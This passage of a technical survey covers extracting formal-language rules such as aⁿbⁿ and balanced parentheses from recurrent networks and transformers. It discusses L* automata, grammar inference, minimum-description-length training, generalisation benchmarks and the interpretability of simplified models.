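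These automata describe aⁿbⁿ and not balanced parentheses, but the conversion itself favours this outcome. No training string has an a after aab, so a good predictor gives a very low probability to an a there, and the threshold rule rejects aababb at its fourth symbol. The network might still count correctly and predict exactly two more b's, which would show that its hidden state tracks depth, but the rule doesn't test anything after the improbable a. For a predicting network, Jacobsson's question about balanced parentheses can therefore mean either whether the network expects a re-opening or whether it handles one correctly when it comes.

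The threshold t also affects which string lengths the network accepts. Suppose the training strings are aⁿbⁿ with n from 1 to 10, equally common, and the network matches their frequencies exactly. After one a, the probability of b is 1/10, so a threshold of 0.2 would reject ab. After ten a's, the probability of another a is zero, so any threshold above zero would reject a¹¹b¹¹. With t at 0.1 or slightly below, the network's language would be exactly the ten training strings. By this definition, a network generalises to longer strings only if it fits the training frequencies imperfectly.

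Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that changing t changes the language and that users need to tune t. In a 2019 paper, they adapted L* to weighted automata, which have numbers on their transitions and can describe a network's probabilities without converting them into yes-or-no answers.

### From a series of automata to a grammar

L* never finishes on a network that counts, but the automata it proposes along the way follow a pattern, which Yellin and Weiss use to write a context-free grammar.

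In the first automaton for aⁿbⁿ, reading *a* leads from the start state to a middle state, and reading *b* leads from there to the end state, so it accepts *ab*. The second automaton also accepts *aabb*. The algorithm compares the two.

1. It follows both automata in parallel and marks the states of the second that already exist in the first.
2. The unmarked states belong to a new piece, which in this case reads ab.
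3. It finds where the new piece is attached, which is the middle state, between the old a and the old b.
4. It records a rule that another ab may go between the a and the b of an existing ab.

The third automaton has another copy of the same piece inside the newest copy, and the rule already covers this addition. The algorithm then converts the rule into a grammar. Once redundant symbols are removed, the grammar is the familiar pair S → ab and S → aSb.

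For balanced parentheses, the automaton gains a loop that reads ab and returns to the state where it began, so it can be repeated any number of times. The grammar then gains the rule S → SS, which places balanced strings side by side. Neither grammar produces the empty string. Whether the extracted automata contain such loops depends on how the network, once converted into a recogniser, responds to an a after a b.

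Real series contain errors, some from the network and others from L*. Yellin and Weiss count how often each piece appears as a new addition and discard any that appears only once, since random errors rarely repeat. Their results were much worse without this step, but requiring more than two appearances often removed correct pieces.

They tested the method on small LSTMs, with two layers of ten hidden units, that had learned to predict strings from 15 languages. They checked each extracted grammar by hand against the one that had generated the training strings.

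| Type of language | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some number of X's, then as many Y's | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Nested brackets, including brackets several symbols long | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Variations on brackets | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The method recovered aⁿbⁿ from 18 automata, in which the ab piece was added 16 times. The languages did not include plain balanced parentheses with one kind of bracket, but they did include a version with neutral letters, for which the method produced a correct grammar. The evidence for that grammar was weak, because the decisive piece appeared only twice in nine automata, the minimum for the algorithm to keep it.

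Three of the four failures involved brackets or blocks with alternative forms, such as "ab or cd". L* sometimes added one alternative before the other, and the algorithm could not combine the two steps into one rule. In the fourth, the automata always required a neutral d between brackets, and the grammar kept this requirement because the vote removes only errors that don't repeat.

### Where the infinite language comes from

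Yellin and Weiss prove that if a set of their rules generates the series and contains nothing unnecessary, the algorithm will find it. The theorem concerns the automata that the algorithm receives, so it doesn't guarantee that the network would continue the series.

Suppose a network accepts aⁿbⁿ for n from 1 to 11 and rejects every other string. L* could in principle finish on this network, and its last automaton would describe the network exactly. If the earlier automata added one ab at a time, the grammar-inference algorithm would still return S → ab and S → aSb. This grammar accepts a¹²b¹², which the network rejects, even though L* had already found the limit of n = 11.

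An isolated error would disappear in a similar way. If a network accepts a¹²b¹¹ instead of a¹²b¹² but is otherwise correct, the unusual piece needed for n = 12 would appear once and lose the vote, so the grammar would be the same as for a perfect network.

Yellin and Weiss intend these outcomes. They want a grammar that can correct the network on deep strings, and they count it as an advantage that a short series can yield the right grammar even if the network generalises poorly. Their evaluation fits this aim, since it compares the grammars with the target languages. Ten correct grammars are therefore evidence that the networks' behaviour on fairly short strings was regular enough to suggest the rule a person would choose, but not that the ten networks had learned unlimited rules.

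### Extracting trees

A different method builds unlimited depth into the representation from the start. Weiss and colleagues describe work by Barbot and colleagues (2021), who also extract context-free grammars from recurrent networks but use tree automata and visibly pushdown languages. *Formal Abstractions of Neural Sequence Models* (Weiss, 2021), a tutorial, places this work in a line of research that extends learning by questions from strings to trees.

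A visibly pushdown automaton has a stack, but the input symbol alone determines whether it pushes, pops or leaves the stack unchanged. If a pushes and b pops, every balanced string corresponds to a tree. Each matched pair of a and b is a node, and the pairs directly inside it are its children. The string aaabbb is a chain of three nodes, while aababb is one node with two children.

A tree automaton processes such a tree with a fixed number of states. It can check that each node has at most one child, which for a single tree is the condition for aⁿbⁿ, or allow any number of children, as balanced parentheses require. Both rules apply to trees of any depth, so a small tree automaton covers the whole language, whereas an ordinary DFA needs new states for each depth. This removes the need for a series of growing automata and a vote on what repeats.

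A learner of tree automata still relies on the assumption about unlimited depth. Yellin and Weiss add this assumption after examining a series of automata, whereas using trees builds it in from the start, because the learner's simplest hypotheses already cover every depth. Using trees also fixes in advance which symbols are brackets, and it excludes the language of all strings with equally many a's and b's, because abba has no tree. Both aⁿbⁿ and balanced parentheses remain possible, and the learner can settle which one a particular network follows by querying it on a tree whose root has two children.

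## Choosing the generalisation by simplicity

Yellin and Weiss had to assume how a finite series of automata would continue before they could infer an infinite language from it. A more general approach is to prefer the simplest rule that fits the evidence, which requires a way to measure simplicity and weigh it against fit.

Jorma Rissanen proposed one in 1978, the principle of minimum description length (MDL). Suppose a sender has to transmit the training strings in as few bits as possible. The sender first transmits a rule, then the strings in a code that relies on that rule. The cost is

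total bits = L(R) + L(D | R)

Here L(R) is the length of the rule R in some agreed code, and L(D | R) is the length of the data D when encoded for a receiver who already has the rule. MDL chooses the rule with the lowest total. The rule has to assign probabilities to strings, because a string with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. For example, a string with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. A very general rule may be short, but it spreads its probability over many strings, so each one takes more bits. A complete list of the training strings fits them closely, but the list takes many bits to encode.

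### Counting the bits

The rule for aⁿbⁿ takes longer to state than the rule for balanced parentheses because it needs a flag for whether a b has occurred, as well as a counter. However, it allows a shorter description of the data, since aⁿbⁿ contains only one string of each even length.

The following calculation illustrates the saving in an idealised case and is not a published result. Suppose both rules give each n the same probability, and the balanced-parentheses rule treats all balanced strings with n pairs as equally likely. There are Cₙ such strings, where Cₙ is the nth Catalan number, so this rule needs log₂ Cₙ more bits than the aⁿbⁿ rule to encode aⁿbⁿ.

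| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced strings | 1 | 2 | 5 | 14 | 42 | 132 | 429 | 1,430 | 4,862 | 16,796 |
| Extra bits | 0 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 7.0 | 8.7 | 10.5 | 12.2 | 14.0 |
| Running total | 0 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 7.1 | 12.5 | 19.6 | 28.3 | 38.8 | 51.0 | 65.1 |

For the ten training strings, aⁿbⁿ saves about 65 bits over balanced parentheses, so it has the lower total if the flag takes fewer bits than that. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) provides a realistic figure for the flag. In its encoding, a network for aⁿbⁿ takes 139 bits and one for balanced parentheses takes 113, a difference of 26. With a 26-bit flag, aⁿbⁿ has the lower total once the training strings reach n = 7, but balanced parentheses have it if the strings stop at n = 6. With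 only ab, aabb and aaabbb, aⁿbⁿ saves 3.3 bits, and with ab alone it saves nothing.

Repeated strings count each time, because the sender has to transmit all the data. Eight copies each of ab, aabb and aaabbb would save enough to offset the 26 bits. Jacobsson's record, with 200 strings of each length, would save about 13,000 bits, so the bits used for the flag would hardly matter.

The result also depends on the probabilities that go with each language. Suppose a source of balanced strings chooses its opening run of a's just as the aⁿbⁿ rule does, but after each b that leaves a bracket open, it opens another with a chance of 1%. The ten training strings contain 45 such b's, and none of them is followed by an a. This costs 45 × log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.65 bits in total. The advantage of aⁿbⁿ has fallen from 65 bits to less than one, although the rival language is still the set of all balanced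 strings. (The figure of 1% itself takes some bits to state.)

Adding the single string aababb to the data rules out aⁿbⁿ, which gives that string probability zero and therefore an infinite code length. The rule with equally likely strings needs 65 bits for the original ten strings and another 2.3 for the new one. The rule with rare re-openings needs only about 7 bits in total to encode whether each b is followed by another b or a re-opening. MDL would then favour a description such as "balanced strings, but nearly always of the form aⁿbⁿ", which is not an option when the choice is only between the two languages.

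MDL can also favour a cut-off at n = 10. If each n from 1 to 10 occurs once, encoding the ten values takes 33.2 bits under a rule that makes them equally likely. It takes 37.6 bits under the best rule that continues with a fixed probability after each a, and so has no upper limit. The difference of 4.4 bits is probably smaller than the number of bits needed to state the limit. But with 200 copies of each string, the difference grows to 880 bits, and MDL clearly favours the cut-off. By Gold's theorem, no method could get both the limited and the unlimited cases right. Most of the MDL experiments on aⁿbⁿ avoid this problem because they draw n from a distribution with no upper limit.

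### Networks evolved for short descriptions

Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, used the MDL total to design recurrent networks. Their code lists each network's units, connections and weights, with every weight written as a fraction. The search began with 125,000 random networks with no hidden units. It repeatedly picked two networks, copied the one with the lower total, changed the copy at random, and replaced the other with it. A change could add or remove a unit or connection, or alter a weight.

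The table compares the resulting networks with the best of 84 configurations of ordinary SRNs, GRUs and LSTMs. For aⁿbⁿ, it gives the share of predictable symbols that the network got right. For brackets, it gives the share of steps at which the network assigned less than 0.5% probability to every forbidden symbol.

| Language | Training strings | Evolved network | Best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
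| aⁿbⁿ | 100 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| aⁿbⁿ | 500 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Balanced parentheses | 100 | 69.9% | 10.9% |
| Balanced parentheses | 500 | 100.0% | 10.8% |
| Two kinds of brackets (Dyck-2) | 20,000 | 99.3% | 89.0% |

With an average n of over 500 in the test strings, a network that missed every ending would also score about 99.8%.

The evolved aⁿbⁿ network is small enough to follow by hand. It has one hidden unit, which adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b. The output for b is on while the count is above zero. The output for a is positive at the start and after an a, but zero after a b. The output for the end of the string is a constant of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. After the last b, the other two outputs are zero, so the end of the string gets all the probability. Lan and colleagues could therefore prove that the network gives every symbol of every aⁿbⁿ string the right probability, to within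 one part in a million.

This network has no separate flag to record that a b has occurred. It doesn't need one, because a predictor can reject an a after a b by looking only at the current symbol. The published values also imply that, given aababb, the network would assign zero probability to the third a. But its count would still rise from 1 to 2, and it would correctly predict the end after two more b's. Lan and colleagues do not describe this test. If this inference is right, the network's predictions describe aⁿbⁿ, while its hidden unit tracks the depth of any balanced string.

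The evolved network for balanced parentheses also permits exactly the right symbols at every depth, but its probabilities are wrong. The chance of opening another bracket is always 30% in the training grammar, but in the network it is about 33% at depths 1 to 3, 20% at depth 4, and lower at greater depths. Deep strings were rare in the training data, so correcting these probabilities would have saved few bits.

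To check that MDL was responsible for the results, Lan and colleagues repeated the aⁿbⁿ search with other objectives. Two of these objectives use regularisation, a penalty on large weights that researchers often add during training to prevent overfitting. An L1 penalty sums the absolute values of the weights, and an L2 penalty sums their squares.

| What the search minimised | Hidden units | Connections | Bits per symbol on test strings |
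|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the network alone | 0 | 0 | 1.585 |
| Bits for the data alone | 126 | 299 | infinite |
| Bits for the data plus L1 | 6 | 23 | 0.553 |
| Bits for the data plus L2 | 6 | 33 | infinite |
| MDL | 1 | 7 | 0.258 |

The MDL network reached the best possible score of 0.258. The networks with infinite scores gave zero probability to a symbol that occurred.

The MDL search did not find a correct network for two kinds of brackets, which require a stack. Lan and colleagues built one by hand to confirm that a solution existed. It totalled 147,804 bits, against 148,497 for the network the search found, so MDL would have chosen the correct network if the search had reached it. They suggest that a stack may be useful only once it is complete, in which case partial versions would not guide the search towards it.

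### How far the evolved networks generalise

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction*, turned the comparison into a benchmark that gives higher scores to networks that generalise further from less training data. To score b, a network must train on 1,000/b strings and pass a test on the next 1,000 × b strings in order of length. A score of 10 therefore requires training on 100 strings and passing a test on the next 10,000.

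The evolved network scored 10 on aⁿbⁿ. It was trained on strings up to n = 20 and was still correct at n = 35,000, where the test stopped because longer strings took too long. An LSTM scored below 1 when no mistakes were allowed. It also scored 10 when it had to get only 99.5% of the predictable symbols right, because that threshold again allows missed endings.

On balanced parentheses, the evolved network scored 2 and all the others scored below 1. No network passed the test with two kinds of brackets. The evolved networks also failed on aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which the 2021 search had learned from 500 strings. Lan and colleagues again attribute the failures to the search.

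The benchmark measures how far a network can count, but not which language it has learned, aⁿbⁿ or balanced parentheses. On aⁿbⁿ, the network passes a step if it gives the correct symbol most of the probability. A perfect predictor for the benchmark's balanced strings gives b, the closing bracket, a 70% chance while a bracket is open, and gives the end of the string a 70% chance at depth zero. It would therefore score 100% on aⁿbⁿ, even though it gives a new opening bracket a 30% chance after every b.

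### An exact LSTM that ordinary training would leave

Evolving networks is slow, so most researchers train a fixed design with gradient descent. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, asked whether better training could lead an LSTM to an exact solution. They built an LSTM for aⁿbⁿ by hand, with three hidden units and fully saturated gates, following Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav. They then trained LSTMs of the same size with 3,360 combinations of settings. The best was correct up to n = 72, although its training strings stopped at n = 21. At n = 73 it began to predict the end one b too early.

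The table gives the lowest loss found in the neighbourhood of each network. The prediction error is averaged over symbols, and both penalties are set to the weakest of three strengths.

| Objective | Near the exact LSTM | Near the best trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error alone | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| With L1 penalty | 250 | 16.7 |
| With L2 penalty | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| MDL | 3,920 | 5,880 |

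Only MDL ranks the exact network first. On prediction error alone, the two networks tie. Another trained network, which had fitted chance patterns in the training sample, had a slightly lower error of 0.357 but got only 65% of the predictable test symbols right. El-Naggar and colleagues had already shown for a single ReLU unit that the exact weights are not optimal under ordinary loss functions.

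The penalties do so badly because the exact LSTM needs large weights to saturate its gates, many of them 127 or 254. An L2 penalty adds 127² = 16,129 for a weight of 127, but only 0.15 for a weight of 0.381. The MDL code instead uses one bit for the sign and 2k + 1 bits for each whole number with k binary digits, so 127, written as 127/1, takes 19 bits, while 0.381, written as 381/1000, takes 41. A small weight can hold a lot of information in its digits, which a penalty on size does not measure.

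Lan and colleagues also report that the exact network is at a minimum of the MDL loss in its neighbourhood, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. They searched a grid of 51 × 51 points along two random directions in a space of about a hundred weights. Almost any step away from weights such as 0, 1 and 127 leads to long fractions, so a network with similarly simple weights that predicted badly might also be at a minimum. The comparison with the trained LSTM is more informative, though the LSTM's training did not reward short fractions. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that a network that makes mistakes could have a better MDL score, but consider this unlikely.

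Abudy and colleagues tested the idea on six languages, including aⁿbⁿ and balanced parentheses, with 500 training strings. They started the search from correct, hand-built networks and compared minimum description length (MDL) with L1, L2 and no penalty. Under the last three, training pushed the networks away from the correct solutions. Training with these standard objectives can therefore remove an exact rule that the network already has, as well as fail to find one.

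MDL also had an exception, the language with two kinds of brackets. The hand-built network took 579 bits, and the search under MDL replaced it with one of 327 bits whose test score was 2.0% off the optimum. The search began from the hand-built network, so it can't have failed to find it. Presumably the smaller network saved more bits on its own description than it lost in encoding the 500 strings. In the 2021 experiment, with 20,000 strings, the exact stack had the lower total, so an exact rule may need a lot of data before its better fit outweighs its extra length.

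### Does a shorter description make a rule more likely to be right?

A standard argument for trusting short rules is that there are few of them. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) states that at most 2ᵏ predictors can have a description of k bits or fewer. A rule that is wrong on a fraction ε of a source's strings fits m random strings from that source with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. The probability that any such rule of at most k bits fits them all is therefore at most 2ᵏ(1 − ε)ᵐ. For rules of up to 139 bits, 500 strings and an error rate of 20%, this bound is about one in four million.

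However, the argument covers only new strings from the same source. If the source stops at n = 10, the argument does not apply to a¹¹b¹¹. It also gives no reason to prefer aⁿbⁿ to balanced parentheses, because the rules for both languages accept every string that an aⁿbⁿ source can produce. Choosing aⁿbⁿ requires comparing the probabilities that the rules assign, as in the 65-bit calculation.

The length of a rule also depends on the code used to write it. For a counter machine, aⁿbⁿ is the longer rule because it needs a flag. For grammars that include the empty string, balanced parentheses are longer, because S → aSbS has one more symbol than S → aSb. In a code based on grammars, aⁿbⁿ is therefore both the shorter rule and the better fit. For finite automata with a nesting depth of at most 10, balanced parentheses are shorter again, with 12 states compared with 22 for aⁿbⁿ.

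Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, partly avoids this problem. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) explains that switching between universal programming languages changes these lengths by at most a constant, whatever the result. The constant becomes negligible for large amounts of data. But it can easily exceed 26 bits, let alone one grammar symbol, so the choice of language could determine which of two rules as short as these counts as simpler.

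Shaw and colleagues constructed a description length for transformers that gradient descent can minimise. On an algorithmic task, it ranked a simple hand-built solution ahead of the alternatives, but standard training from random weights did not find that solution. A smooth objective therefore does not guarantee that training will find the best-ranked solution.

The case against weight penalties is not quite settled. Musat (2026) proves in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* that, for a type of transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly, the smallest possible L1 or L2 weight penalty for a function grows at the same rate as K/log₂ K, where K is the function's Kolmogorov complexity. The theorem assumes that every weight is a multiple of a fixed step and that no weight exceeds a fixed limit, so a network can't store information in the digits of a small weight or use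 ever larger weights. It also concerns the network with the smallest penalty, which training may not find, and holds in the limit as K grows. It is therefore compatible with the results for a small LSTM on aⁿbⁿ, a language whose rule is very short.

Another approach, prequential coding, avoids choosing a code for the weights. The sender transmits the examples in order and encodes each one with a network trained only on those before it. The total code length includes the extra length caused by bad predictions early in training. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that this extra length, called the regret, is an upper bound on a description length for the trained weights. That description length depends on which weights the training method tends to produce. A rule therefore counts as simple if this kind of training reaches it easily, even though a person might not call it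 simple.

### Simplicity in training and simplicity in extraction

In all the aⁿbⁿ experiments described above, MDL helps to choose a network. If the search succeeds, the network itself is simple, and a short rule can describe it faithfully. Lan and colleagues' proof for aⁿbⁿ is an example, since it starts from the evolved network's weights.

Extraction starts from a trained network, so preferring a simple rule does not change how the network behaves. If D is the set of training strings, MDL selects a good description of the language without using the network. For MDL to describe the network, D has to consist of the network's answers. Existing extractors differ in the same way. Omlin and Giles fitted the smallest automaton to the training strings, while L* fits it to the network's answers.

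L* has to fit every answer, so a single odd mistake can add many states. A two-part code can describe such a mistake more briefly. The network that predicted eleven b's after twelve a's is an example. If D contains its answers for n from 11 to 20, the sender could transmit the rule "n b's after n a's" and then the exception. Identifying which of the ten answers is different takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and giving the number of b's takes a few more. The full message is faithful to the network, and removing the exception leaves a description of the language.

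*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) simplifies transformers after training by pruning them and translating what remains into short programs in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. The test languages include balanced parentheses with depth limits of 2, 3, 4 and 12. For most tasks, the training inputs had at most 50 symbols, but pruning used inputs of up to 150, so the simplified program can reflect how the network behaves on inputs longer than those it was trained on.

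The same change would matter for the LSTM that failed at n = 73. If the data are its answers up to n = 72, the shortest rule is probably aⁿbⁿ. Extending the data to n = 1,500 would require adding a correction to that rule for strings from n = 73 onwards, and a leaky counter could then take fewer bits to describe.

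## Testing an extracted rule on strings outside the training set

The rule aⁿbⁿ would perfectly match the LSTM that fails at n = 73 in any test that stopped at n = 72. Testing larger values of n would reveal the failure, but it would not show how the network responds to strings of another form, such as aababb. A test set therefore needs strings that differ from the training strings in several ways, such as length and symbol order, with a separate score for each.

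### Directions of testing

Longer aⁿbⁿ strings are the obvious first test, because they belong to both aⁿbⁿ and balanced parentheses. A rule that rejects a¹¹b¹¹ is wrong for either language, though it may describe the network correctly. Testing on these strings can reveal a cut-off or a drifting count, but not whether length or nesting depth causes it, because both increase with n.

Separating depth from length requires strings with re-openings. The string a(ab)¹⁹b, in which ab occurs 19 times between the outer brackets, has 40 symbols, like a²⁰b²⁰, but a maximum depth of only 2. Comparing the errors on the two strings helps distinguish a leaking forget gate from mismatched steps. But a network that cannot handle re-openings at all would fail on a(ab)¹⁹b for a different reason, so short, shallow strings such as aababb should be tested first. The depth of the re-opening should vary too, since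 an eleven-state machine like those that Jacobsson extracted could process aababb correctly but fail on aaababbb.

The test must include ungrammatical strings, because otherwise a rule that accepts everything would score 100% on balanced parentheses. The most useful are near misses, such as aab, abb and abba for aⁿbⁿ. If the network accepts or rejects whole strings, one can compare its answers directly with the rule's. If it predicts symbols, one can check at each step whether it gives forbidden symbols a low probability.

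After the first forbidden symbol, the language no longer provides a correct answer, because no continuation can repair the string. For aⁿbⁿ, this happens at the fourth symbol of aababb. One can still feed in the rest of the string and compare the rule with the network, but this tests only fidelity, meaning whether the rule matches how the network counts.

### An invented example

Suppose someone trains a network to accept aⁿbⁿ for n from 1 to 10 and to reject strings such as aaabb, where all the a's come first but the numbers of a's and b's differ. An extractor then returns the rule "accept if the depth never falls below zero and ends at zero". The table gives invented results for this rule on 40 strings.

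| Test strings | Rule agrees with network | Rule correct for aⁿbⁿ | Rule correct for balanced parentheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ, n = 1 to 10 (training strings) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| aⁿbⁿ, n = 11 to 20 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| aababb and nine other balanced strings with a re-opening | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| abba and nine other strings that fall below depth zero | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

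The rule accepts every longer aⁿbⁿ string, so the one disagreement there is a string the network wrongly rejects. On the ten strings with re-openings, the rule accepts all ten and the network rejects eight. The rule is wrong about all ten if the target is aⁿbⁿ, and right about all ten if the target is balanced parentheses. The network is right about eight under the first target and two under the second. In either case, the rule describes the network poorly. The rule's perfect score in the last column is not evidence about the network, because the rule is the definition of balanced parentheses.

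The rule aⁿbⁿ would agree with this network on eight of the ten re-openings and do as well as the other rule on the remaining strings, so it describes the network better. It doesn't explain why the network accepts the other two re-openings. More tests might show, for instance, that the network accepts re-openings only at depth 1.

The extracted rule agrees with the network on 31 of the 40 strings, or 77.5%. Adding 60 short strings on which they agree would raise the figure to 91% without changing the rule or the network. A pooled score mostly reflects the mix of strings, so it is better to report each row separately. The rule probably scores low on re-openings because the extractor merged states, such as those after a and aab, that no recorded string distinguished. The eight disagreements on re-openings are counterexamples of the kind L* uses to separate such states, so they could be used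 to repair the rule.

### How the test procedure changes the score

A network's score on longer aⁿbⁿ strings can depend on the order in which they are presented. When strings follow one another with no marker between them, the network starts each string in the hidden state left by the previous one. In *Improving Procedures for Evaluation of Connectionist Context-Free Language Predictors* (2003), Jacobsson and Tom Ziemke surveyed eleven papers on networks that predict aⁿbⁿ or aⁿbⁿcⁿ. Some papers presented the test strings in random order, some from short to long and some from long to short, and six did not clearly state the order.

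To measure the effect, Jacobsson and Ziemke trained SRNs on strings up to n = 10, with 120 runs for each of the three orders. In 265 of the 360 runs, a network learned all the training strings. They then tested the best network from each of these runs on streams containing 1,000 strings of each length up to a maximum.

They also had to decide how to summarise uneven results. If c(n) is the share of strings aⁿbⁿ that a network gets right, they define

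cᵣ(1) = c(1)
cᵣ(n) = cᵣ(n − 1) × c(n)

so that success at one length counts only if the network also manages all the shorter ones. In their example, a network gets every string right up to n = 6, 91% at n = 7, 10% at n = 11 and none at n = 12, but all of them at n = 13. Its reach is 6 if it has to get every string right, and 11 if one correct string of each length is enough. The isolated success at n = 13 doesn't count.

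The table shows the average reach when the test strings went up to n = 100.

| Order in training | Random test order, every string right | Random test order, at least one right | Short to long, every string right | Long to short, every string right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.8 | 12.6 | 10.8 | 11.9 |
| Short to long | 2.0 | 14.1 | 8.1 | 11.4 |
| Long to short | 1.3 | 14.0 | 5.0 | 10.6 |

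For networks trained from long to short, the average ranges from 1.3 to 14.0 depending only on the test procedure. When the random test contained no strings beyond n = 10, these networks averaged only 4.1 under the strict criterion, although they had learned all of those strings in the original order. A familiar string can therefore be a new test if it follows a different string than it did in training. Adding longer strings to a random test also lowered the strict scores, presumably because a failure on a long string leaves the network in an unusual state when the next string begins.

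Jacobsson and Ziemke recommend testing strings in random order, requiring all or nearly all of them to be right, and raising the maximum length in steps, which also applies to testing a rule. A rule that returns to depth 0 after every string cannot reproduce an error that depends on the previous string. To detect such errors, one can run the network on each string twice, once from a fixed starting state and once within a stream of strings, and compare the results.

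### Strings the network never meets

An extractor that searches through all possible inputs automatically tests a network on unfamiliar strings. In *Reducing Complexity of Rule Extraction from Prediction RNNs through Domain Interaction* (2003), Jacobsson and Ziemke compared this breadth-first search with recording only the states that a network visits on strings from its task. They used 100 networks for each of three tasks, and all 300 predicted every predictable symbol correctly. The tasks were 0ⁿ1ⁿ with n up to 10, the stream of ba, dii and guuu, and a sequence in which the two preceding bits determined every third bit.

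The search added many states that the networks never visited during their tasks. It added the most for the stream of ba, dii and guuu, where it tries all six letters at each step although usually only one can come next. For 0ⁿ1ⁿ, it could test strings such as 00011110, which has one 1 too many before the next 0.

The search also needed a fine grid for 0ⁿ1ⁿ. Each hidden unit's range had to be divided into at least 21 intervals before the extracted machine was consistent with the data, and for 15% of the networks this never happened. As the grid became finer, the number of states settled for only 5% of the 0ⁿ1ⁿ networks. But it settled for only 2% of the networks trained on ba, dii and guuu, whose language is regular. Jacobsson and Ziemke conclude that growth in the number of states, which Blair and Pollack used as a sign of a non-regular network, does not reveal the type of language when the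 network is a predictor. (They add that even machines that seemed to settle might have grown on a still finer grid.)

They recommend recording over searching, particularly for realistic tasks with many possible inputs. Recording is suitable for describing how a network handles its normal inputs, but the only evidence about aababb comes from the states they call irrelevant. Breadth-first search is still a poor test of such strings, because it continues from just one hidden state in each cell. It is better to extract the rule from recorded strings and then run the network on chosen strings with re-openings.

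### Different mechanisms behind the same answers

Work on transformers gives reasons to doubt that reading a rule directly from a network's parts can replace testing it. At each position, a transformer's attention heads take weighted averages of information from that position and earlier ones, whereas a recurrent network carries a hidden state from one symbol to the next. Researchers often interpret a head by looking at its weights.

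Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, tested the natural interpretation of how a transformer matches brackets, which is that a head finds the most recent bracket still open, as if looking at the top of a stack. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of fewer than 28 symbols, with two kinds of brackets and a maximum depth of 4, and tested whether the models could predict the closing bracket at the end of a string. All the models reached at least 97% accuracy on strings like those in training, but most did not have stack-like attention.

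Wen and colleagues compared attention patterns from 40 random initialisations by summing the squared differences between attention weights. On one 16-symbol string, the average difference was 2.20 for models with position information and 2.27 for models without it. Random patterns would differ by 2.85, so the attention patterns of models with similar accuracy had little in common. They also prove that a two-layer transformer can generate the language at any length with uniform attention, which gives every earlier position the same weight and so doesn't reflect the brackets' structure.

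To predict optimally at every length, a model must make the contributions of matching brackets to its second layer cancel. The proof assumes that the first layer's output depends only on a bracket's kind and depth. If the contributions do not cancel, inserting the same matched pair many times into a string with one bracket still open produces a combined effect that grows with every insertion and eventually outweighs the signal from the open bracket. The model can then no longer predict the correct closing bracket.

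Based on this argument, we can test any network by inserting a matched pair into a string, which should not change which brackets remain to be closed. Inserting ab after the first a of aabb gives aababb, and inserting more pairs at the same place gives longer strings that need the same ending. Wen and colleagues used a similar idea in training, penalising the model when nested pairs placed in front of a string changed its predictions. This improved accuracy on strings of 400 to 500 symbols, about 16 times the training length.

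Their results are evidence against interpreting models one component at a time. But a rule extracted from a network's answers can describe several models equally well, even when their attention patterns differ. It may no longer fit them all equally well on longer strings, where the models' accuracy also differed.

### Simplified models on new strings

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, measured how well a simplified version of a transformer matches the original beyond the training data. They trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings with 20 kinds of brackets and a maximum depth of 10. One test set kept bracket structures from the training set but changed the kinds of brackets, so that ([]) might become {()}. Other test sets had new structures within the training depths, or more deeply nested strings.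 The original models were perfect on structures from the training set, nearly perfect on new ones within the training depths, and about 75% accurate on deeper strings.

Friedman and colleagues then simplified the representations that determine attention in the second layer. One method kept only the few directions in which these representations vary most. The other replaced each representation with the centre of its cluster, a method they compare to rule extraction from recurrent networks. They fitted both simplifications to 1,000 training sequences.

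With only four directions, the simplified models made nearly the same predictions as the originals on familiar structures but deviated considerably on new ones, where the originals still got almost everything right. A version with eight directions also did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Someone who studied only the simplified models would underestimate how well the originals generalise.

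A third simplification gave all the attention to the position with the highest weight. It matched the original closely on familiar and new structures, but did slightly better on deeper strings. It is therefore hard to predict from a good match on familiar data whether a simplification will do better or worse than the original on other strings. Extracted machines can also do better or worse than their networks. A machine with no transition for an eleventh a does worse than a network that counts further, while Omlin and Giles's automata were more accurate than the networks they came from.

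Friedman and colleagues suggest that simplifications fitted to familiar data capture coarse features, such as whether the depth is odd or even, and lose finer ones that matter on harder strings. Including deeper strings in the fitting data might help, but weakly represented features could still be lost. They found a similar gap in models trained on Java code. Simplifying one attention head that helped copy earlier words left 75% of such predictions unchanged on Java, but as few as 61% on other programming languages. Deeper nesting within Java caused no clear gap, perhaps because other features of human-written code help predict the brackets.

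### Programs recovered from transformers

A simplified program can do better if the fitting data include longer strings. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* counts a program as faithful if it gives the same answers as the transformer at every scored position in at least 90% of inputs. For formal languages, each answer is the set of permitted next symbols. Transformers for 14 languages remained accurate on strings of 51 to 150 symbols after training on shorter ones, and the method found faithful programs for nine of the 14. It found none for the three languages whose transformers did not generalise to longer strings.

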